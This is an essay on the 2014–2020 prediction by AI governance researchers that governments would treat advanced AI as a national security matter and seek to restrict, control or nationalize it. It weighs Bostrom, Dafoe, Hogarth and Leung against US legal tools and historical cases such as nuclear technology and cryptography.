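# The prediction that governments would treat advanced AI as a security matter and seek control of it

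## How AI was developed when the prediction was made, and what tools governments had

Between about 2014 and 2020, a small group of researchers in AI governance, the study of how institutions can best handle advanced AI, predicted that governments would come to see the technology as a national security matter. They expected governments would then restrict its spread, seek power over the companies building it, and perhaps take those companies over.

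The prediction contains four claims, and the first could come true without the last. The security claim is that governments would treat advanced AI as a national security matter. The closing claim is that they would restrict who may obtain AI research, chips or finished models. The control claim is that they would seek power to compel, direct or block what AI companies build and release. The ownership claim, by far the most drastic, is that some state would nationalize a leading AI company or run the leading project itself.

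Stated American policy at the time did not favor government control of AI. *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018), an article in the defense trade publication C4ISRNET, reported that officials at the Pentagon and the White House budget office wanted industry to lead the development of new technologies, and that the administration's National Security Strategy left the research to the private sector. Google had just announced an AI center in Beijing to draw on Chinese expertise, which suggests it did not expect Washington to start guarding its research. Officials who accepted the prevailing expert view also had little reason to plan for advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, said experts generally agreed that AI with human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks was many decades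 away.

### AI research in 2017 and 2018

Most basic AI research was public, so competitors and foreign governments could read most of the methods for free. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that researchers published because they wanted recognition and believed in scientific openness. Some companies kept work private, but Dafoe thought this work mostly applied existing techniques and was not research toward general AI. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, an inventory of the US government's legal tools, wrote that researchers still posted new findings online almost immediately, and that even Apple, long more secretive than its rivals, had a website about its AI research.

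Most advances in AI came from companies and universities, and private funding far exceeded the US government's, according to Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (July 2017), a Harvard Belfer Center study that also drew lessons from earlier military technologies. The Congressional Research Service reported that American technology companies invested an estimated $20–30 billion in AI in 2016, while the Defense Department's unclassified spending on AI that fiscal year was just over $600 million. The department's figure for the next year was over $800 million, according to the Service's updated report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019).

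By the 2016 figures, companies spent about thirty to fifty times as much on AI as the Pentagon did. The ratio is rough because it leaves out classified programs and civilian agencies, and because it depends heavily on what counts as AI. Fischer and colleagues cite a broader count that includes advanced computing and puts defense research at around $1.8 billion in fiscal 2017. The companies' investment was still at least ten times that amount.

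AI was typical of a long decline in the government's role in research. Fischer and colleagues report that the federal share of American research and development fell from 65% in 1960 to 24% in 2016. In the semiconductor industry, which makes the chips AI runs on, American companies spent $38.7 billion on research in 2018, while the government spent about $1.5 billion a year. The Defense Department was a key customer in the industry's early days, but by 2017 it accounted for less than 1% of chip purchases and had lost most of its influence over what chipmakers chose to develop.

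*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) pointed out that corporate AI research grew out of decades of public investment, including the grants behind the Google founders' graduate work and the research that led to Siri, and that the federal government was still a major funder. But funding research doesn't always give the government control over it. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in American universities, lets grant recipients run their own projects. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has more control because its program managers help set a project's technical direction and check whether it meets its milestones.

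When security agencies took a direct interest in AI, they wanted applications. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, describes Project Maven, in which the Defense Department used neural networks to classify images from drone video because its analysts could not keep up with the volume. It also describes a 2016 DARPA contest in which machines attacked one another's software and patched their own. The contestants relied mostly on hand-written rules and used little machine learning. Neither was an attempt to build general AI. Even using commercial AI for defense work met resistance, and Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work for the Pentagon.

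### What the main terms mean

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The early predictions mostly concern AI at or near that level, so a government's indifference to the image classifiers of 2017 is little evidence of whether the predictions were right.

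"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. The term became common only after 2018. Writers that year tended to say "advanced AI", which Dafoe used for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those that existed then.

Developers produce such a model by training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation needed to produce the weights. For a frontier model, this takes large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The difference between chips and information matters for the closing claim, because customs officers can stop chips at a border, but no one can recall a published idea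 or, for practical purposes, a leaked file of weights.

Securitization means treating a subject as a matter of national security, so that exceptional measures seem justified. It changes how officials regard the subject but does not by itself bring any particular law. Nationalization means transferring a private company, or decisive authority over it, to the state, most clearly when a government buys or seizes the company. Some writers also use the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual growth of government power through contracts, rules and pressure while the shareholders stay the same. The line between ordinary regulation and soft nationalization is a matter of judgment.

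### The legal tools

A government that wanted to act on AI would already have had some tools. Much of American law on strategic technology dates from the Cold War, and in March 2021 Fischer and seven colleagues, including Dafoe, published an inventory of the powers that might apply to AI. Most of those powers are decades older than the inventory. It leaves out two that are relevant here, supply-chain exclusion and the power to demand information from companies.

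Export licensing is the broadest of the tools. A company needs an export license from the government to send a controlled item abroad. The Commerce Department keeps the list of controlled goods, software and technical data that have both civilian and military uses, and a blacklist of foreign organizations called the Entity List. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". At a laboratory with many foreign researchers, a control on a technique could therefore limit who may work on it. The rules generally do not cover published research, so in 2018 they did not apply to most AI research.

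The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, includes two powers that are easily confused. The first is the priority order, which requires a company to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine why anyone would use this power on AI software, because it suits goods that come in quantities. They thought it was better suited to chips or time in private data centers. The second is the demand for information, which requires companies to answer questions and hand over records, for instance so the government can judge whether an industry could meet defense needs. It does not require them to make, sell or withhold anything.

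Procurement lets the government set terms, but only for companies that want its contracts. A contract can specify what a system must do, who may see it and who holds the rights to the work. Under the usual defense terms, if the government paid for all the development, it may use and disclose the technical data for any purpose. If the company paid, the government must keep the data internal. If both paid, the government may use the data for government purposes, including work by other contractors.

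Supply-chain exclusion lets the Defense Department bar a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems if it finds that an adversary could use the supplier's product to spy on or sabotage those systems. The department can also keep other contractors from using the product as a component. In 2018 Congress set up a similar procedure for the whole government. The main concern then was foreign products, such as network equipment from Huawei of China and antivirus software from Kaspersky of Russia.

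The United States screens foreign investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. The committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can recommend that the president block or unwind them. In September 2017 President Trump blocked a Chinese-backed takeover of Lattice Semiconductor, a maker of programmable chips. A 2018 law let the committee also review minority stakes in sensitive businesses if the stake gives the investor access to unpublished technical information, a board seat or a say in important decisions. Screening does not apply to a company that raises its money within the United States.

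Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can issue a secrecy order forbidding inventors to disclose what is in their patent application if publication would harm national security, even when they have taken no government money. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Violating one can bring a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. At the end of 2019, 5,878 orders were in force, only a small share of them on private inventors. AI researchers usually put their results online and often never sought a patent, so the office could suppress little of their work this way.

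Classification ordinarily covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the government can classify a contractor's work for it but not a company's own research. The exception is nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information relevant to making them is secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. Fischer and colleagues thought a similar rule for AI highly improbable. Many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional, and Congress had adopted the nuclear rule when the government itself had done the research in secret, whereas companies were doing the leading work in AI and publishing it.

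Fischer and colleagues' ranking of their ten "levers" is a useful record of how things looked in early 2021. They called the ranking subjective, and it concerns the levers' use for explicit national security purposes.

| Lever | What the government does | Likelihood of use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Commissions projects and awards grants | Already in use, more likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Blocks or limits foreign stakes | Already in use, more likely |
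| Export controls | Requires licenses for controlled items | Already in use, more likely |
| Visa vetting | Refuses visas in sensitive fields | In limited use, more plausible |
| Expanded visa pathways | Admits more foreign specialists | Major reforms unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Suppresses patent applications | Perhaps in isolated use; extensive use highly unlikely outside a security crisis |
| Prepublication screening | Asks researchers to submit papers for review | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
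| Defense Production Act | Requires companies to supply goods and services | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
| Antitrust enforcement | Sues dominant companies, or holds back from suing | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" classification | Makes a whole field secret from the outset | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |

Apart from funding, the tools already in use all applied to foreign buyers, investors and visitors. Those that would force an American company to do something, or silence it, were near the bottom of the list. In terms of the four claims, the tools for closing were available and partly in use, while those for control looked like emergency measures.

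Fischer and colleagues had reasons for that order. Powerful companies led the research, and they could sue, move abroad, or threaten to. Restrictions were costly because the chip industry depended on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to a degree that had no parallel in trade between the United States and the Soviet Union. And researchers used to publishing everything would resist secrecy. But Fischer and colleagues assumed roughly normal peacetime politics. They wrote that with enough alarm about national security, Congress could create entirely new powers and the president could draw on wartime or crisis authority, but they left those cases out of their study. Nationalization would have been one of those cases, because none of the ten levers lets the government take ownership of an AI company.

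## What the early texts said and how they argued

Fischer and colleagues left nationalization out of their 2021 inventory, but researchers had been writing about it for years. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom raised it in 2014, and over the next five years several others wrote about milder kinds of state action. Most of these writers did not predict outright that the state would step in, and how guarded they were affects who deserves credit for what happened later.

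An author who forecasts an event claims that it will probably happen. One who makes a conditional statement claims only that it would happen if something else came first, and nobody can test that claim until that condition is met. One who poses an open question commits to very little.

### Forecasts, conditionals and open questions

The oldest and boldest statement of the prediction is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom wrote that governments would likely seek to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to a "takeoff", the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. He added that a powerful state might also try to acquire projects in other countries through bribery, espionage or even military conquest, or destroy a project it could not acquire. The nationalization forecast applies only if a government believes that takeoff is near.

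Bostrom then considered whether governments would notice that superintelligence was approaching. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, which he attributed to the common view that superintelligence was not imminent. If prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance of it arriving soon, the major agencies would probably start to monitor the people doing the research. Bostrom was less definite about whether governments would take control. They could "promptly" nationalize any project that made enough progress, and they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas if political elites took the danger seriously.

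Bostrom then gave reasons why governments might miss a breakthrough. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and a secret project could pass for ordinary software development. The subject might become taboo among officials if it were associated with hype or a discredited figure, and industry might lobby to keep suspicion away from a profitable business. He could not rule out a total failure by intelligence agencies, and thought one especially likely if the breakthrough came early, before the public had heard much about the issue.

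In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020, first drafted in 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what good policy would then look like. They did not forecast state control. They came closest when they argued that if countries were about to fail to coordinate, and the failure would be catastrophic, someone should be able to take drastic measures in time, perhaps including intensive global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous scientific knowledge. They were arguing that closing off research could be justified in an extreme case, and gave no reason to expect a government to do it, so the paper should not be credited with a correct prediction if one does.

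Of the early texts, *AI Nationalism* (June 2018), by the investor Ian Hogarth, reads most like a set of forecasts. Hogarth predicted that continued rapid progress in machine learning would bring about a new kind of geopolitics. Countries would enter an accelerating arms race, a phrase he meant mostly figuratively, and would protect their "national champions", block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade. Funding research came first, blocking foreign acquisitions, investments and partnerships came near the end, and nationalizing key companies came last.

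Hogarth was one of the few to give even a rough date: he expected much more activity at the bottom of this list over the next few years. But he did not say that any particular government would nationalize anything. He dwelt on Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, for £400 million, and expected political leaders to ask whether they should block such deals or even reverse them. He also expected laboratories to stop publishing some important research to avoid helping malicious users. He predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because for the time being it would care more about competing with China.

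Hogarth was also partly an advocate. He thought Britain would be better off with an independent DeepMind and wanted the British government to protect its AI companies. But he called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped AI would eventually become a global public good.

Dafoe's research agenda, which supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, came out two months later. He wrote that if general AI came to be regarded as a critical military or economic asset, it was "possible" that the state would seek to control, close and securitize AI research and development. He asked other researchers to study how probable this was, under what circumstances it would happen, whether it would happen before AI had transformative capabilities, what tools states had, and what companies could do in response. He came closer to a forecast in a passage on the world economy, where he wrote that once AI gave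 countries a strategic military benefit, the logic of international security would likely dominate economic considerations, or at least heavily shape them. Dafoe was predicting, conditionally, that governments would treat AI as a security matter, but he left open what they would do about it.

The most systematic treatment was Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). She studied what she called strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses and can both produce great economic value and substantially affect national security. She modeled the relations between the state, companies and researchers as such a technology matures.

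In Leung's model, researchers make the early breakthroughs, often with state money, because the state will take risks that companies won't. Companies then move in, pay for most of the research and hire the researchers, and the state becomes a customer with limited influence. When something disturbs this arrangement, such as sharper rivalry with another country or public alarm about the technology, the state uses its lawmaking power to regain influence, mainly by controlling what crosses the border and improving its own access to what companies make. Leung checked the model against the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She placed AI in the middle, commercial stage from 2013 onward, so the state's attempt to regain influence was still mostly ahead.

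She drew three main predictions from this. The US government would use tools such as export controls to constrain AI companies and researchers. Companies would split between those willing to work with the state on defense and those that refused. AI researchers would lose political influence, although they seemed at the time to be gaining it.

Leung did not predict nationalization, and she called her predictions conservative by design. Her model was built from recurring patterns, so it could not account for exceptional events, and she named some that might prove it wrong. AI companies might become more powerful than any before them, or tension between the United States and China might let the government mobilize its industry far more successfully than she predicted.

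Of the five texts, only Bostrom's contains a forecast that governments would try to take ownership, and that forecast is conditional. The agreement among the texts is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, because Bostrom and Dafoe wrote one of them with Carrick Flynn, Leung worked at Dafoe's center and he examined her thesis, and Hogarth thanked one of her colleagues there for feedback.

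### The argument in steps

None of these authors set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their pieces, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will give a large military or economic advantage to whoever has it.
2. Governments will notice this in time to act.
3. They have the means to restrict or direct AI companies, or can get them quickly.
4. Rivalry between states will make holding back look more dangerous than acting.
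5. Governments will therefore treat advanced AI as a security matter, restrict its spread, seek control over the companies and perhaps take them over.

The conclusion depends on all four earlier steps. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%. The 80% figure is hypothetical and only illustrates how quickly the probability falls when an argument needs several plausible steps.

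Hogarth gave the fullest account of the advantage that AI would bring. He argued that the country that invested best might have the strongest economy, and the one that invested earliest might gain military supremacy. He thought the deepest source of instability was that AI would speed up science, so that one country might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion power plant.

But an advantage can be large without being the kind a government would want to monopolize. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a later reply to the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes this objection. If advanced AI is a single powerful system that can do anything on command, governments will fight hard to keep it from everyone else. If it is more like an ingredient that goes into thousands of products, each with its own tools and know-how, a government can guard its military uses and leave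 the rest of the industry alone. The objection limits what follows from the first step without refuting it. An advantage spread across the economy is a reason to worry about rivals and perhaps to deny them some inputs, but taking over a company makes sense mainly if that company is about to gain a decisive advantage, the situation Bostrom had in mind.

Governments noticed AI in general quite early. Leung counted more than two dozen countries with national AI strategies by the end of 2018. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In the United States, DARPA promised $2 billion for AI research over five years, and Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) summarizes the commission's 2021 report as concluding that AI was a strategic technology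 that required government oversight, investment and control in national security applications.

The security claim began to come true for reasons that did not depend on Bostrom's trigger, which was scientists believing that superintelligence was close. The rest of the prediction may still depend on it.

Officials and theorists sometimes worried about different things. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes frontier AI regulation in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain to national security concerns, especially that malicious people could use the models to make cyberweapons or biological weapons. That worry gives a government reason to test models and limit who may use them, but much less reason to want the most powerful model for itself.

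Governments may also notice a danger without acting on it. Dafoe gave the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not very significant. This effort failed, and within months public alarm had changed American technology policy and led to the creation of the agency that became DARPA. A visible shock may therefore matter more than what intelligence agencies know. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner similarly expected frightening demonstrations of AI to help create a consensus for government action.

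What governments can do depends on what they are trying to restrict. Bostrom thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer, but he turned out to be wrong about the most capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that training these models takes huge, expensive and visible infrastructure and a steady supply of advanced chips, so international governance can concentrate on five to ten companies.

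Published ideas and leaked weights are still much harder to stop than chips. Leung expected export controls to have limited effect on AI software, and expected companies and scientists to resist them. The argument for government control is weakest for ownership, since no ordinary legal tool lets the US government take ownership of a company.

The argument depends most on rivalry, which is also its least reliable part. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to cut off its rival, but it may also have a reason to leave its own companies alone. Hogarth based his antitrust forecast on the second reason. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. An executive could make the same argument against licensing, safety rules or nationalization.

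The forecast failed. Leung recorded that American antitrust authorities were investigating both companies by mid-2019. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. Competition with China did not stop the government from acting against its own champions, but these were ordinary competition cases and provide little evidence about whether rivalry makes governments seek control for security reasons. Rivalry most clearly supports the closing claim, because export restrictions are aimed at the rival. It could make governments more or less likely to seek control or ownership, depending on whether officials think doing so would speed the companies up or slow them down.

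### Objections and replies

Bostrom himself raised the most obvious objection, that states notice things late. Even the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, started only after an extraordinary effort by a few physicists. Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt still had doubts about the project when it was at full scale. An AI takeoff could leave governments far less time. Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as one that takes hours, days or weeks, and no legislature could nationalize a company in a few days unless it had prepared beforehand.

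Hogarth replied that states have tremendous inertia but can also build up incredible momentum. The Manhattan Project had no employees in 1941. Within three years it had spent the equivalent of $25 billion in 2016 dollars and employed more than 100,000 people. The project shows what a state can do in wartime when it believes an enemy might get the bomb first, not what it usually does. Still, if governments were late to notice AI's importance, the prediction would fail only if the last stage of development were very short. If AI improves over several years in public view, a slow government has several chances to notice.

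A second worry is that the people who know how to build the systems would leave. Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research in 2018. If so, a government that drove out even a few dozen would seriously damage the project it wanted to control. Google's experience that year seemed to show how much power such people had. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, about a dozen resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

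Leung thought Google's withdrawal from Project Maven might prove an anomaly. Amazon kept selling its facial recognition software to government customers after employees and civil liberties groups objected. Microsoft employees wrote open letters against the company's work for the immigration authorities and its bid for a large Pentagon contract, but neither letter succeeded. Anduril, a newer defense company, began working on Project Maven, plausibly in Google's former role. Leung also expected governments to make it harder for researchers to move and exchange research, through visa restrictions, deemed-export rules and perhaps prepublication review.

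Her examples are good evidence that some companies will sell to the state regardless of what their staff think, but weaker evidence about nationalization. An engineer who puts up with colleagues working on a defense contract might still quit if the government became the employer, and none of the cases from 2018 tested that.

Officials may also know too little about AI to control it. Hogarth took it as obvious that the seven biggest technology companies were ahead of any government in machine learning. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that AI is a black box to a decision-maker who cannot follow the technical arguments, and that the accredited experts make cryptic and sometimes conflicting pronouncements about it. They also warned that governments might rush through badly designed rules, or design good ones that could not keep up.

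But a government can control something it couldn't build itself. Bostrom noted in 2014 that the US military controlled the scientists and engineers who created the atomic bomb. Officials need to be able to give orders and check whether people have obeyed, and they can hire or contract for some of the other skills. Checking an AI company's compliance takes technical knowledge, so a lack of expertise would probably make control clumsier. It might also push officials toward blunt measures such as bans and blacklists, which take less understanding to impose than detailed rules about training.

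Economic ties between countries are another reason for restraint. Leung argued that global supply chains and markets had made it much more expensive for even the most powerful state to retreat behind its borders. Hogarth conceded that money and talent were crossing borders in growing amounts. Between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed investments in American startups rose from 19 to 31, and American-backed investments in Chinese startups rose from 5 to 20. He answered that AI would be so disruptive that states would have to put their own citizens first. He asserted this more than he argued for it, though governments could also cut the ties.

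In June 2023, the sociologist Mark Carrigan criticized Bostrom's version on different grounds, calling it politically naive in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. He objected above all to the assumption that technology companies were not already tied to the national security apparatus.

By 2018 Google was analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon and Microsoft was providing cloud computing to the Air Force. Bostrom wrote as if the state and the AI project had no ties at the start, with intelligence agencies watching from outside until it was time to take over. If the two already have contracts with each other and share staff and interests, the state may get what it wants without taking over the project.

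But Carrigan's point weakens the prediction less than the post's title suggests. If companies and security agencies were already close, the security claim could come true more easily than Bostrom thought, and only nationalization becomes less likely. The charge of exaggeration is also a little unfair to the book. Carrigan quoted the passage about monitoring and prompt nationalization but left out the discussion that follows, in which Bostrom explains why agencies might miss the breakthrough and why politicians might ignore agencies that noticed it. A better target would have been the forecast at the start of the paragraph before the quoted passage, that governments would "likely" seek to nationalize a project near takeoff.

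### What would count as a hit

The prediction is split into four claims mainly because the objections affect some parts of it much more than others. The security claim depends on little more than the first two steps. The closing claim also requires some rivalry and a tool that works on foreigners, and governments have many such tools. The control claim requires a government willing to legally compel companies at home, which can sue, lobby and threaten to leave. The ownership claim requires all of that, plus a belief that the advantage is too decisive to leave in private hands and a legal way to take it.

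Later texts make similar distinctions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that governments were always going to assert authority over AI, but that they aim to control strategic applications, not to own the underlying science. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a matter of degree. The most extreme case is a single project for artificial general intelligence under direct government control, which would not require literal nationalization but could have much the same result. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, public-private partnerships and government-led coalitions as forms a national project might take.

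The table sets out what would count for and against each claim.

| Claim | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A government imposes binding measures on advanced AI and justifies them by national security | Officials call AI a security matter in strategies and budgets, but no exceptional measures follow | Officials treat AI as an ordinary commercial or consumer matter |
| Closing | Binding rules limit who may obtain at least two of these: chips, research, model weights, finished models | Binding rules cover only one of them | Governments only propose rules, or companies keep secrets by their own choice |
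| Control | A government uses or formally invokes legal force to make a leading company build, change, release or withhold a model | A government gains influence through contracts, voluntary agreements, reporting duties or informal threats | Companies face only the laws that apply to every business |
| Ownership | A state takes over a leading company, gains decisive authority over it, or runs the leading project | A state takes a minority stake with special rights, or joins a project in which companies keep the final say | The state is only a customer, funder or regulator |

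Chip controls alone would count as only a partial success for the claim about closing off research, because the early authors were thinking at least as much about knowledge. Dafoe wrote about closing research and development, and Leung expected the state to try to stop the spread of "technologies, knowledge, and talent". A company's voluntary secrecy doesn't count toward this claim, though it would support Hogarth's separate forecast about laboratories.

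The prediction is that governments would seek control, so an order counts in its favor even if a court later strikes it down. Whether governments gain control and whether they keep it are separate questions. An order that officials withdraw after two weeks is evidence of what they wanted, but poor evidence of a lasting shift in power from companies to the state.

For ownership, a "leading" company or project has to be one that could plausibly be building the world's most capable model. Many states could run an AI laboratory that is years behind, which would tell us little about Bostrom's forecast. It also makes sense to judge each government separately, starting with those that have leading developers on their territory. The early texts mostly refer to "the state" or "governments", and if it were enough for one government anywhere to do what they predicted, the prediction would be very hard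 to prove wrong.

### Traps in scoring

Dafoe's best-known sentence cannot turn out false. He wrote that state control was possible, which would have been true even if every government had ignored AI until 2050. Hogarth and Leung deserve credit for making predictions that could fail. Hogarth ruled out antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, and he was wrong. Leung's prediction about export controls would have been wrong if the United States had let anyone buy any AI technology.

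Conditional forecasts are also hard to judge because readers can disagree about whether the condition has been met. Bostrom expected monitoring to begin once it was a common belief among prestigious scientists that there was a substantial chance of superintelligence being "just around the corner". "Common", "prestigious", "substantial" and "just around the corner" can all be read in different ways. Someone who thinks that point came in 2023 can count every later year without nationalization against him, while someone who thinks it has not come can count none of them. The fair course is to say which reading is being used, and to treat the absence of nationalization before the condition is met as no evidence either way. But if a forecast's defenders can always say that the condition has not yet been met, the forecast deserves less and less credit as AI becomes more capable.

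The early forecasts' successes look more impressive in hindsight than they were. Hogarth's list of nine actions runs from research grants to nationalization, so almost any AI policy will match something on it. In April 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* described government control as predictable and said the only surprise was that AI companies had believed they would be exempt. It looked less predictable five years earlier, when the 2021 inventory, which Dafoe helped write, ranked the tools for compelling American companies near the bottom. Any favorable assessment of the early forecasts should take that ranking into account.

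The last difficulty is that governments do many things to AI companies for reasons that have little to do with security, such as protecting jobs, raising taxes, enforcing competition law and favoring their friends. Even Hogarth's prediction was as much about economic protection as about defense. When France announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, it could have had either motive or both. Dafoe noted that fear of China extracting technical know-how from Western companies arguably motivated President Trump's trade war. That fear is both economic and military.

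The stated reason for a measure is some evidence of its motive, but officials sometimes invoke national security because it gives them stronger legal powers or makes courts more reluctant to interfere. What the measure does is better evidence. A ban on selling a chip to one rival's military suppliers makes little sense without a security motive. A measure that falls on a single domestic company after a public quarrel might have several motives. It can still count as control, but it supports the security claim only if there is evidence that officials were worried about the technology itself.

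## How states dealt with earlier strategic technologies

The early writers could not test their predictions on AI itself, so several looked at how governments had treated earlier technologies. Some compared a few cases in detail. Others later took a longer list of inventions and counted how many the government ended up controlling. Nearly all of this evidence is American, so it is a poor guide to what China or France would do.

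### Four military technologies

In their 2017 Harvard study, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber capabilities and biotechnology, which the US government controlled to very different degrees.

The US government's control was most complete over nuclear technology. It built the first bombs itself, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Companies could not own power reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, and the government has never let a private company develop its own nuclear weapons.

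In aerospace, private companies designed and built most aircraft, while the government bought many of them and limited sales abroad. Allen and Chan used a British mistake to show why exports mattered. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union the Nene, a Rolls-Royce jet engine. Soviet engineers copied it, and a version powered the MiG-15 fighters that Western pilots later faced over Korea.

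The US government paid for much of the early research on computers and networks but then had little say over who used the results. It did protect its own use of them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that the United States runs classified networks, SIPRNET and JWICS, that are physically and logically separate from the public internet.

The United States had worked on biological weapons for nearly thirty years when President Nixon announced in November 1969 that it would stop making them and destroy its stockpile. Allen and Chan linked the decision to the falling cost and complexity of such weapons, which made them more useful to America's weaker enemies than to America. None of the people who made early predictions about AI gave much attention to the possibility that a state might decide it would be safer if nobody had a powerful technology.

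Allen and Chan concluded that radical changes in technology produce radical policy ideas, and that governments have to both promote and restrain commercial activity. They compared earlier strategic technologies by how destructive, expensive and complex they were, how easily they moved between civilian and military use, and how hard it was to monitor a rival's work. They worried that AI might be a worst case because it could be destructive, cheap, useful to everyone and hard to monitor.

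Predictions about cost were half right, since a frontier model is very expensive to build but cheap to copy. The four cases support different predictions about what governments will do. Based on the atomic bomb, one would expect state ownership of AI, whereas the internet suggests that the state would build a secure version for itself and leave the rest to the market.

### Leung's cases

Leung wanted cases closer to AI, so she picked technologies with large civilian markets as well as security uses. They were aerospace since 1957 (this time mainly space technology), modern biotechnology since 1953, and cryptography since 1970.

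The government had the most power in the space industry because, with rare exceptions, the companies relied on its contracts. In 2019 that still included newer companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin. The one serious conflict was over exports. In the 1990s American companies were launching commercial satellites on Chinese rockets, and in 1998 Congress tightened the export rules because it worried that China was learning about missiles from the launches. Two of the satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, complied quietly. Leung counts this as a win for the state over industry.

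Biotechnology started in universities, with public funding that carried few conditions. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that inventors could patent engineered organisms, and private investment soon far exceeded the government's. Security officials became heavily involved only after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001. Congress then restricted foreign researchers' access to the field, and the government set up a board to advise on research that could be misused. It also limited funding for some experiments that alter pathogens. Biodefense spending by the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, rose from $53 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2007. But biotechnology companies stayed private, and the government bought its biodefense supplies from them.

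In all three industries, Leung found that the state came to depend more on commercial products as the technology matured, and worked harder to stop companies from spreading them abroad. This supports the closing claim of her model. She had also expected the public to turn on companies that sold to the state, but found this only in cryptography. She had expected researchers to clash with companies over ethics, but found this only in biotechnology, where they argued mostly about patents.

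Leung attributed the differences to whether a technology began as a defense project, whether the industry needed the government as a customer, and whether the public paid attention to the companies. On the first two factors, AI looks much more like biotechnology than aerospace. Researchers and companies developed it mainly for civilian purposes, and the companies sell mostly to businesses and consumers. Leung thought it plausible that a state would be less willing to constrain an industry with civilian origins, which would count against the control and ownership claims, but she said her cases did not provide enough evidence to test the idea.

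Leung's definition of a "strategic" technology excludes any that governments ignored, so we learn very little about the security claim from finding that governments cared about all three. The cases are better evidence of what governments do once they care. Even there, she came up with her three explanations after seeing where the model was wrong, and with three explanations for three cases, a good fit is unsurprising.

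### Cryptography, where closing failed

For much of the Cold War, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, dominated advanced work on codes. Academics then began doing their own research. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two people to communicate secretly without having shared a key beforehand. Their method made it practical for strangers to encrypt ordinary messages, which the NSA would then have trouble reading.

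The NSA first tried to restrict cryptography research. According to Leung, it privately pressed academics to withdraw papers and conference talks, sought restrictions on government grants for cryptography, and asked researchers to submit their work for review before publishing it. The government also used patent secrecy orders. Many researchers went along with the voluntary reviews, but the NSA soon accepted that it could not stop publication. By the 1980s it had mostly turned its attention to the products companies were selling.

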